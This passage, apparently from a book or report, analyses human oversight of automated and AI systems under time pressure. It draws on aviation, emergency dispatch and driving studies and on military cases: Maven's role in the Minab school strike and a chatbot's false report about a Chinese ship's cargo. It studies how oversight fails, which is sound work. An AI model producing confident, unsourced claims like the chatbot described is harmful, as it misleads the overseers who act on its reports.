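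In general, if *T* is the time budget, *b* the time for the necessary steps and *r* the time to check one reason, the number of reasons that fit is

(*T* − *b*) / *r*, rounded down.

If the operator has 25 seconds and the necessary steps leave 12 for checking, she can check two of the software's reasons at 5 seconds each. The necessary steps take the same time however little she has, so a small cut in the total can remove most of the checking. If the software takes 5 seconds to produce its advice, she can check only one reason. If she has 12 seconds in total instead of 25, she can't check any reasons or even complete the turn.

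Designers who measure how long people take to read a display usually get an average, which is the wrong figure to design for. Suppose half the operators check a reason in 3 seconds and the other half take 7. A designer using the 5-second average might conclude that there is time to check two reasons. With two reasons, the fast half finish in 19 seconds, but the slow half take 27 and miss the deadline every time.

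The same operator's response time also varies from one occasion to the next. If her total time with two reasons averages 23 seconds and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, she will take longer than 25 seconds about 31% of the time. With one reason, an average of 18 seconds and the same spread, she will do so about 4% of the time. The designer should decide how often a late response is acceptable and work back from that, using times from tired and busy staff as well as fresh ones.

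People also differ in how much transparency helps them. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that a more transparent display helped people who scored higher on a measure of attention make better use of advice, but did not help those who scored lower. An average across both groups would show a moderate benefit that neither group experienced.

### Fast and slow operations

Operations differ in how much time staff have, whether they can undo a mistaken response, and how soon they find out if the machine was right. The times below are rough, typical figures.

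| Operation | Time to act | What staff can undo | When they learn the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 15 to 35 seconds after a command to climb or descend | A needless climb | Within a minute or so |
| Emergency call about a cardiac arrest | A few minutes, with survival less likely after each one | Sending an ambulance, but not a delay in sending it | When the ambulance arrives |
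| Air traffic control | Several minutes for a predicted conflict, under two for a last-minute alert | Most changes of course or height | Within minutes |
| Ship navigation | 10 to 30 minutes in open water, much less in a channel | An early turn, but a large ship may need kilometres to stop | Within the hour |
| Deterioration in hospital | Minutes to hours | A needless call to the doctor | Hours or days later, sometimes never |
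| Nuclear control room | Seconds for automatic shutdown, often tens of minutes for the crew | Many valve and pump settings, but not damage to the fuel | Minutes to hours |

In most of these operations, staff can undo a needless response but not a missed emergency. When time is short, this favors responding first and checking afterwards, as long as needless responses are not so common that they use up the ambulances or doctors.

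The feedback shown in the last column affects how well staff can learn to use the machine. A pilot who obeys a command to climb soon sees whether another aircraft was there. A nurse who calls the doctor because of a high risk score may never know if the patient would have deteriorated, since the treatment changes the outcome. More time to decide does not bring better feedback, as ward staff have plenty of time but learn little about whether the score was right.

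### Transparency with half the time

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested whether a transparent display protects people from the effects of hurrying. They used the same kind of uncrewed-vehicle task as the experiments with the Recommender. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide, and the display showed either a little or a lot of the reasoning behind the advice.

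When participants had only 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. With the more transparent display, they used it more accurately, trusted it more and found it more usable. But transparency did not reduce the harm done by time pressure. To illustrate with invented figures, accuracy might fall by seven points with either display, from 75% to 68% with the plain one and from 82% to 75% with the transparent one.

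This result suggests that the extra information did not mainly save people work, because then it should have helped most when they were short of time. It also suggests that at least some people could read it in 12 seconds, because otherwise its benefit should have disappeared. Tatasciore and Loft conclude only that time pressure can affect how people process the information.

According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the gain from transparency in the time-pressure experiment came more from accepting correct advice than from rejecting incorrect advice, and participants became more inclined to agree with the advice. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their experiments on this task, transparency increased hits but not correct rejections. This research therefore offers little support for adding reasons to a display to help hurried operators catch the machine's errors,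 although operators may well accept good advice more often, which is also useful.

### The order of advice and judgement

The order in which people see evidence and advice seems to matter more when they are in a hurry. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments that appear to conflict. In one, by Rastogi and colleagues, people saw an AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, and more time made them more likely to accept it.

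The two results are consistent if people in a hurry stay with whichever answer came first, which was the AI's in one experiment and their own in the other. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a review of AI in emergency medical services, reaches the compatible conclusion that people rely more on an AI if they have had little time to look at the case beforehand, and follow it less blindly if they have enough time afterwards.

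In a third experiment that Mastrianni and colleagues describe, people under time pressure responded faster and with similar accuracy when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision. Having people decide first may therefore not always be best, because deciding twice takes time. If the AI is usually right, the delay may do more harm than the errors it prevents. None of the three experiments tested experts.

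*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images on their own, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

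Participants working alone were wrong by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, the averages were 11.7 and 12.2. The countdown seems to have reduced accuracy much less when participants had the AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The AI round also always came second, so practice may have helped.

Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the right side of 25%, the level that a certain genetic test requires. In 38 of 560 cases (about 7%), the AI turned a correct judgement into an incorrect one by this measure. This happened equally often with and without the countdown. In 29 cases, the AI did the reverse. Although the estimates became more accurate on average, slightly more of the changes across this threshold were for the worse.

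The errors in those 38 cases were larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4. The researchers take this as a sign that time pressure makes over-reliance more severe, but with only 19 cases in each group and a wide spread, the difference could easily be due to chance. They have better evidence that people relied more on the AI. On a scale where 0 means keeping one's first estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown. Relying more on the AI might be sensible, since a person whose own estimate has become less accurate has a reason to give more weight to the advice, provided that the advice has not become worse too.

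In a luggage-screening experiment by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey, participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to find a dangerous item in an X-ray image. The shorter time made them less accurate when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less of the image when they had the aid or had less time, and they were always less accurate with the aid than the aid was by itself. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) found that military cadets and officers felt slightly less responsible for a decision when they had 4 seconds to make it rather than 15.

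### Fast advice and slow advice

If a machine needs time to become accurate, its designers have to choose between earlier advice and better advice. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets that showed the view from a drone flying over a dark landscape. They had 2.5 seconds after each object came into view to say whether it was a target. A marker over the object turned red or blue to show the AI's opinion. The fast AI gave its opinion at once and was right 78% of the time, while the slow AI took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds longer and was right 90% of the time.

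When the AI was right, participants were correct 87.1% of the time with the fast AI and 90.3% with the slow one. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 50.2% and 61.1%. Baker and colleagues describe the 50.2% result as "blind compliance", which is too strong, because people who blindly followed wrong advice about a yes-or-no question would never be correct.

The comparison cannot show that speed caused the difference, because the two AIs also differed in accuracy, and participants may have watched a 78% reliable AI differently from a 90% reliable one. Baker and colleagues' preferred explanation is still plausible. With the slow AI, people had about a second to look at the object and form an opinion before the marker changed colour, which is consistent with the experiments on what comes first.

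Combining the published averages gives a less dramatic result. Participants would have been right about 79% of the time with the fast AI, one point better than the AI alone, and about 87% of the time with the slow AI, three points worse than the AI alone. On these figures, participants did better with the slow AI, but their checking lowered its accuracy.

Baker and colleagues also simulated teams by combining the answers of people who had worked separately. When the AI was wrong, teams of eight reached 74% accuracy with the fast AI and 100% with the slow one, because people with the fast AI tended to make the same mistakes. With 50 objects per block and three blocks for each AI, the slow AI would have made only about 15 mistakes, so the 100% figure rests on few cases. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the six blocks were divided between the two AIs or between two levels of workload.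 For both reasons, the result needs to be replicated before anyone designs a system around it.

### When the machine acts for the pilot

Some emergencies leave too little time for a system to advise its operator. Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It is meant to protect pilots who faint during a tight turn, become disoriented or concentrate on a target for too long. The software continually predicts where the aircraft is going and compares an escape path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to clear the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

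A warning cannot help a pilot who has fainted, so the system has to pull the aircraft up itself. But F-16 pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, and an unnecessary pull-up could spoil an attack or send the F-16 towards another aircraft. The developers therefore put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions with the ground third.

Auto GCAS limits nuisance activations by waiting. Flight tests suggested that a pilot who was aware of the ground would pull up with about a second and a half to spare. The system acts later than that, so if it acts, the pilot was probably not going to pull up. Waiting also makes its prediction more accurate, because the flight path has less time to change. The pilot can override the manoeuvre, which limits the harm if the system is wrong.

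Joseph Lyons, the Air Force researcher who proposed two-way transparency, has studied what pilots think of the system. Nhut Ho, Lyons and colleagues interviewed pilots during its first years of service and found that they generally trusted it, though with some scepticism. Pilots trusted it more because it performed reliably and because they had heard stories of pilots it had saved. In a separate survey, Lyons and colleagues found that novice pilots trusted it about as much as experienced ones but were more prone to complacency.

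Before the system acts, marks in the pilot's forward view move towards each other. Some pilots' comments in the interviews also suggested that this cue could change how they flew. A pilot might routinely use the marks to judge how low to go, even though the system is meant as a last defence. In this way, transparency about a safety system can lead people to use up its margin.

These studies measured attitudes. A pilot has no time to decide whether to trust a particular pull-up, so trust matters earlier, when the pilot decides whether to leave the system switched on. The system's record, its limits and the reason it waits so long to act are useful for that decision, and a pilot can learn them all on the ground.

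### When the machine alerts the dispatcher

Emergency dispatchers have slightly more time, and they are awake and talking to the caller. When someone's heart has stopped, the dispatcher has to recognise it over the telephone, send help and tell the caller how to do chest compressions. In Copenhagen, researchers gave dispatchers software that analysed calls and estimated the likelihood of cardiac arrest every second. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a 16-month randomised trial of the software.

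When the software suspected a cardiac arrest, the alert was randomly either shown to the dispatcher or hidden. In the main comparison, which covered 654 confirmed arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of those with a visible alert and 90.5% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. Recognition took an average of about 1.7 minutes in both groups.

The software raised the alarm after about 1.4 minutes, some 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised the arrest. Dispatchers who saw the alert took 20 seconds after it was raised to recognise the arrest, and those who did not see it took 22. Those who saw it seem to have carried on with their questions until what they heard convinced them.

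They have a good reason, because more than 80% of the alerts were false. The rate was that high because fewer than 1% of the calls involved a cardiac arrest. The software also didn't explain its alerts, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses it as an example of unexplained medical AI.

A list of the words that triggered the alert might not have helped much, because the dispatcher had just heard them. A short prompt to ask whether the patient was breathing normally could have been more useful. The answer would give the dispatcher new evidence within a few seconds, whatever had triggered the alert.

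The trial could also have missed a real benefit. The researchers chose its size to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but that was impossible because the dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of the arrests without the alert. The result is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about seven points. Even a gain of two or three points would matter for an alert that is easy to display.

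Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and made 1,519 more full emergency responses, a 2.7% increase in ambulances dispatched. That is about 28 extra responses for each additional arrest recognised. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances are free and how often a faster response would save a patient.

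The researchers called for more work on compliance before anyone put such a tool into practice, but the project continued after the trial. An independent assessment led by Roberto Zicari, published later in 2021, described the system as in use in Copenhagen. This shows continued interest in the tool, but does not show whether dispatchers had begun to benefit from it.

### Taking back control

A machine that normally acts by itself may have to hand control to a person at short notice. Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control* (2017), measured how long this handover takes with 20 drivers in a large moving simulator. The car drove itself while the driver answered trivia questions on a tablet. For situations it couldn't handle, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the car sounded a chime and displayed a request to take over, usually 10 seconds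 ahead and sometimes only 5.

The drivers took control after an average of 4.1 seconds, but in many cases their gaze took more than 20 seconds to return to a normal pattern of watching the road, and their steering took up to 30 seconds to settle. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that there may be a gap of 15 to 25 seconds in which someone is driving but could miss a hazard. They did not test the drivers with a hazard during this gap, so the study doesn't show how many would have crashed. An earlier study they cite found similar times of about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 to stabilise the car.

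A longer warning helps only if people use the extra time. In another experiment that Schwarz and colleagues describe, drivers had either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. Both groups could take over in time, but those with five seconds braked more and had less time to check their blind spots. Schwarz and colleagues gave their own drivers 30 seconds' notice of a motorway exit, in three increasingly urgent stages. The largest group waited about 22 seconds to take over, until just after the most urgent warning. They may have begun to look at the road earlier, but the study suggests that designers cannot count on drivers using all of a long warning.

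A forced handover is hardest when it is most needed because, as Bainbridge explained, the situation is unusual and the person has had no time to get a feel for it. If the machine hands over control only after establishing that it cannot handle the situation, part of the time budget is already gone. A planned handover on an empty road has none of these difficulties, so success in planned handovers is weak evidence that forced ones are safe. The 24 Army aviators also understood the situation better when they could choose whether to accept a handoff.

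A safe handover can take longer than a car's sensors allow. If a driver needs 4 seconds to take control, 20 to regain full attention and 3 to brake or steer, a car at 100 km/h travels about 750 metres in those 27 seconds. If its sensors can detect a blocked lane from only 250 metres, the driver has 9 seconds. A better explanation of why the car is handing over control would not provide the other 18. The car has to slow down or stop by itself, as the car in the simulator would have done if a driver had not responded.

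### Waiting for an alert that never came

People who supervise machines remotely may also make the opposite mistake and take over when they should wait. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 participants watch videos from three to nine automated vehicles at once and call for help if a vehicle was stuck. A timer showed how long each vehicle had been stationary, and a message gave the reason. The border of each video was green while the vehicle was moving and normally turned amber after the vehicle had been stationary for 10 seconds. Amber meant that the stop was probably temporary.

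Near the end of each session, the researchers left out the amber alert for one long stop. Participants then intervened more often, both for vehicles that needed help and for vehicles that did not, although the researchers had expected them to miss vehicles that needed help. Bogg and Birrell think the amber border had reassured people that the vehicle had detected the stop, and that without it they felt an urge to act.

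Participants might also reasonably have suspected a fault, because without the alert the border stayed green, the colour for a moving vehicle, while the timer and the picture showed that the vehicle had stopped. The altered event always came last, so fatigue or experience could also have affected their responses. Whatever the reason, the operators treated the missing alert as information. Staff will come to expect an alert that appears reliably for months, and they will act differently if a designer removes it or lets it fail silently.

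Participants' comments suggest that the display should show boarding and exiting progress during long stops. More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, when participants could not see whether anything was progressing. A message that two of three passengers had boarded would have given participants a reason to wait. The timer showed only that the stop was getting longer, and participants were more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still.

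### How to use the available time

When a person has less time than the necessary steps take, a better display cannot help. The designer can instead let the machine act, or gain time by slowing the operation down or keeping it farther from danger. Automatic action suits cases like the F-16, where the machine has good information, acts only at the last moment and does little harm if it is wrong. If none of these options is possible, nobody should run the operation, as Bainbridge concluded about failures that unfold within seconds.

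When people have time to act but not to deliberate, their organisation can deliberate in advance. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, recommend prepared routines, including "plays" like those of a sports team, in which a short command starts a sequence everyone has practised. They also recommend agreeing on who will tell whom what, and how much the machine may do by itself. They based this advice on earlier research and two workshops with experts, and have not tested it as a whole.

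Such an agreement could combine the strengths of the Copenhagen software and the dispatchers. When an alert appeared, the system could send an ambulance at once while the dispatcher asked about the patient's breathing. The dispatcher could then recall the ambulance if the answer was reassuring. The emergency service would have to agree beforehand on how many needless departures it would accept, and suspend the rule when ambulances ran short.

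When operators have time to check only one or two reasons, the designer has to choose which to show. A useful measure is how often a reason would reveal a serious error, divided by the time it takes to check. For example, if one reason takes 10 seconds and would reveal an error in 12% of cases, while two others take 5 seconds each and would reveal different errors in 10% and 8%, the two short reasons would together reveal errors in up to 18% of cases in the same 10 seconds. They therefore belong on the main screen. The long one can go in a second layer for operators who have time, although the adaptable-transparency studies provide little evidence that operators will open it more often when the stakes are high.

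Everything else can come before or after the event. Before a shift, staff can learn where the machine tends to fail and practise taking over from it. After the event, they can find out whether the machine was right and why. This feedback is especially valuable when the outcome becomes known only later or elsewhere. A dispatcher who hears between four and five false alerts for every true one will mostly remember the false ones, unless someone tells her which of the alerts she ignored turned out to be cardiac arrests.

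## Human oversight and the power to stop a mistake

The Copenhagen dispatchers could ignore an alert, and an F-16 pilot can override an automatic pull-up. Organisations often point to this kind of power when someone asks whether a machine is safe. Oversight means that a person is assigned both the duty and the power to notice and stop a machine's mistakes. A dispatcher who may overrule the software, but whose managers judge her only on how fast she clears calls, has the power without the duty. A safety officer who reads a monthly summary of errors has the duty but can't stop any of them.

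### Approving, vetoing and monitoring

Suppose a pump on the ward can calculate changes to a patient's dose of a blood-pressure drug. The hospital could require the nurse to approve each change before the pump makes it. It could instead give her a veto, so that the pump announces each change and makes it two minutes later unless she cancels. Or it could have her only monitor, so that the pump changes the dose on its own while she watches several pumps and switches one off if it seems to be going wrong. On the ten-level scale of automation, approval is level 5, a veto is level 6 and monitoring starts at level 7.

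The three arrangements differ most when the nurse is called away for ten minutes. If she has to approve changes, the pump can't make a wrong one while she is gone, but it also can't make one that the patient urgently needs. With a veto, both changes go ahead. If she only monitors, the pump could make several wrong changes before she gets back. Approval therefore suits work in which failing to act does less harm than acting wrongly. It would not work for an aircraft system that has to act because the pilot has fainted.

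Approval may not be the strictest of the three when requests are frequent. A nurse who approves forty changes a night may press the button out of habit, and might notice more by looking once an hour at a graph of dose against blood pressure. Approval also covers only what the machine proposes, so the nurse has nothing to review if the pump fails to propose a change that the patient needs.

### The argument for a human final decision

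The usual argument for human oversight is that machines make mistakes a sensible person would not, so if a person has the final decision, serious harm requires both to fail. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that people tend to think of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who saw a computerised warning of an American missile launch in 1983, correctly judged it to be false, and decided not to alert his superiors. The 2024 agreement between the United States and China that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons reflects the same idea.

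Petrov later explained that the system had shown only five missiles, and that he expected a real first strike to involve far more. He based that expectation on knowledge of nuclear war that did not come from the warning system. He also had a few minutes to think, the technical training to doubt the system, a post in which his judgement counted, and the courage to risk being wrong.

A person can stop a machine's mistake only if they have information independent of the machine, time to use it, the skill to spot the error, the authority to stop the action and the willingness to do so. Suppose that each condition holds in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones hold. The person then stops 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the machine's mistakes. If 20 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the person fails to stop about eight of them.

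A second reviewer whose errors were independent of the first's would reduce the eight missed mistakes to about three. But if the first reviewer missed them because of an outdated record, and the second relies on the same record, the second review will catch few of them.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) draws on philosophical work on responsibility to reach a similar list. An overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Authority falls under causal power, and independent information under access to knowledge. Self-control is a useful addition because a nurse at the end of a double shift may know what to do and want to do it, but still fail to keep her attention on it. The requirement for fitting intentions rules out an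 overseer who mainly wants to finish her list or protect herself from blame. A display can improve access to knowledge but does much less for the other three conditions.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight, treating it as a problem of detecting errors. The signal is a faulty output, which the overseer must pick out from many sound ones. Independent evidence can improve her ability to tell them apart (her sensitivity), while workload, orders and the likely consequences for her affect how readily she objects (her threshold).

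When mistakes are rare, the overseer is under constant pressure to raise her threshold for stopping a recommendation. In the example with 20 wrong recommendations out of 1,000, suppose she stops 80% of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. Of her 114 stops, 98 are needless. If her superiors complain about the delays and she cuts her needless stops to 1% of the sound recommendations, she will catch only about 42% of the wrong ones, even though her sensitivity has not changed.

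People do seem to relax in this way. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and went along with answers they knew to be wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Keating cites a report by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that picked out suspected Hamas members for attack, even though it was wrong in up to 10% of cases. Both are examples of misuse, but the second may have resulted as much from orders and pace as from the personnel's opinion of the system.

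Sometimes the overseer has little other information to check the software's output against. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US raid in Syria in which image-recognition software from the Pentagon's Project Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. According to a survivor, the men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two of them died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. A person made the decision, but most of the surveillance equipment was pointed at the compound that the special forces were raiding, so the commander probably had little other information about the vehicle.

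### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Just Security notes that experts thought the missile fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, which no other country in the conflict is known to operate. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, but Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack (The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), summarising Bloomberg's reporting).

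The casualty counts differ. The UN mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the total at 175 or more in March.

Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

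How the school became a target is less certain. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, when EconoTimes reported on it, or by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Most of what is known about the decision therefore comes from anonymous sources.

People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Maven Smart System then included it in its recommended targets for the first day. Maven is command software made by Palantir that grew out of the earlier project. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combines radar, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, and suggests which unit should strike a target and how. Bloomberg's sources thought that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations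 too much, but did not claim that the software ordered the attack.

In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen reports a different failure described by CNN's sources, in which senior commanders bypassed warnings in important databases that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times investigation which found that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school.

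Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on sources who blame people. Public information showed a school at the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason for doubt. Both this and CNN's account of explicit warnings could be true, although they seem to conflict. Someone reviewing a single target might have seen nothing odd about it, while the commanders approving the whole list knew that much of the data was old. Members of Congress asked whether a human had verified the target, and in March Military Times reported that they were still waiting for an answer.

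#### Pace and staffing

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. One reviewer checking 1,000 targets in turn over 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. Nobody has published the actual review time per target, which could be far longer because many people would have shared the work and some of it must have been done before the war.

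Staff also faced a different kind of time pressure from a dispatcher. A dispatcher can't choose how soon a cardiac arrest must be treated, but a building stays where it is, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. The school had stood outside the base's wall for about ten years, so if staff had too little time to check it, that was because the plan didn't allow enough.

There may also have been too few of them. Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. Bryant, a targeting specialist interviewed by ProPublica, worked as an adviser in the Pentagon's new civilian-protection programme until cuts forced him out in 2025. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during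 two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. He also thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

#### Which conditions failed

If these accounts are right, the first problem was a lack of independent information. Maven's recommendation agreed with the military's records because it drew on them, so a reviewer would have been wrong to take that agreement as confirmation. Willingness was also lacking, because the commanders had the authority to hold back targets with old data and, according to CNN's sources, chose speed. The shortage of specialists would have reduced the available skill. Even so, a person apparently made the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes so, and Pentagon officials maintain that commanders always decide on strikes.

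An accurate explanation of Maven's reasoning would probably not have helped, because it would have repeated the error by giving "Revolutionary Guard naval facility" as the reason for the recommendation. A message reading "nose too high" on the 737 MAX would likewise have repeated the faulty sensor reading. A reviewer needed information about the data, such as the date someone last verified the site, next to a recent satellite image and an ordinary public map.

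Even that might not have been enough, since CNN's sources say commanders saw and bypassed warnings about the age of the data. Instead of only warning them, the software could have blocked any target with an old record until an analyst had verified it again, which might have been more effective. Hypothetically, if 300 of 1,000 records were too old and each took half an hour to check, 25 analysts could check them all in six hours. That is a small delay for an attack planned in advance, although commanders would need an exception for a missile launcher about to fire.

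It is hard to say how much Maven is to blame. The record was wrong before Maven used it, and people have made similar errors without AI. O'Connor recalls that the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. On the reported facts, Maven mainly added speed and an unwarranted appearance of confirmation. Investigators also considered whether AI or data-processing software had caused the mistake, according to The New York Times (2026), but have not published a conclusion.

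#### The changes to Maven

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a recommendation, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more public information to the process and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

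These changes address the right problem, because public information about a school gives the reviewer facts missing from the old record. But a flag helps only if staff have the time and the orders to act on it, and the earlier warnings seem to have failed because staff lacked the time or the orders. Analysts may also come to treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a site is military. Maven cannot correct the official databases, as The Yeshiva World notes, so an error that one analyst catches may still be there for the next.

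Oversight should also include checking strikes afterwards. Cohen reports that the military completed two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week, but that by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace it. Other sources said Central Command had restricted the investigation's findings to a handful of officers, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have learned from them. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without such checks, the military can't estimate how often its reviewers catch a bad target.

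### The report about a Chinese ship

In the second case, somebody did stop the mistake. On 18 September 2026, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), about a report that had circulated in the US military that spring. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises for the shipping industry what CNN's four anonymous sources described.

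An analyst in a special operations command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air, and two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Officials then examined the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and thought it had almost started a war. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

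The Pentagon has not confirmed any of this. An official told Europa Press (*EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026) that the department was committed to verifying intelligence rigorously and using new technology responsibly, but declined to discuss specific reports or plans.

According to CNN, the analyst had the first chance to catch the error, but either did not compare the answer with the manifest or lacked the skill to see that it was wrong. The report looked like any other intelligence report, so the people who received it may not have known that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told Keating that bad officers have always left out the uncertainty behind their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

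The officials who halted the operation seem to have met all five conditions. They went back to the original intelligence, had time to read it, recognised the error, and were able and willing to stop an operation that was under way. But as Keating points out, CNN's report does not explain why they checked. The military has a working safeguard if a procedure requires such a check before any boarding, but it was only lucky if one official happened to be suspicious. One success is not enough to tell which is true, and according to Schuler's summary, the military has no single standard for verifying information generated by AI.

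A clearer display could have helped much more here than in Minab, because the reported error was in the chatbot's interpretation, not in the intelligence it was given. The report could have printed the relevant lines of the manifest beside the claim about nuclear components and noted that a chatbot had made the identification. A reader who knew about such cargo could then have checked the claim within minutes, as the nurse checked the patient's weight in the dose warning. A paragraph of the chatbot's reasons would have been less useful and might have made the report more persuasive. Even with a clearer display, a manifest can be vague or false, and secrecy rules may prevent many readers from seeing the intercepts.

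### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act excludes military systems, so it covers neither case, but it contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware that people tend to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires the organisation using a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk systems include software that ranks emergency calls, like the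 kind tested in Copenhagen.

As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to a list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

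The US military's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023, replacing a 2012 version), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot. It allows some weapons to choose targets by themselves while an operator watches and can intervene. It also requires realistic testing, training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand.

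The directive is written for weapons, so it is unclear how far it covers software that helps staff list targets. A cruise missile sent to coordinates that an officer has approved raises few questions under the directive, because a person chose the target. In Minab, the problem was the information used to make that choice.

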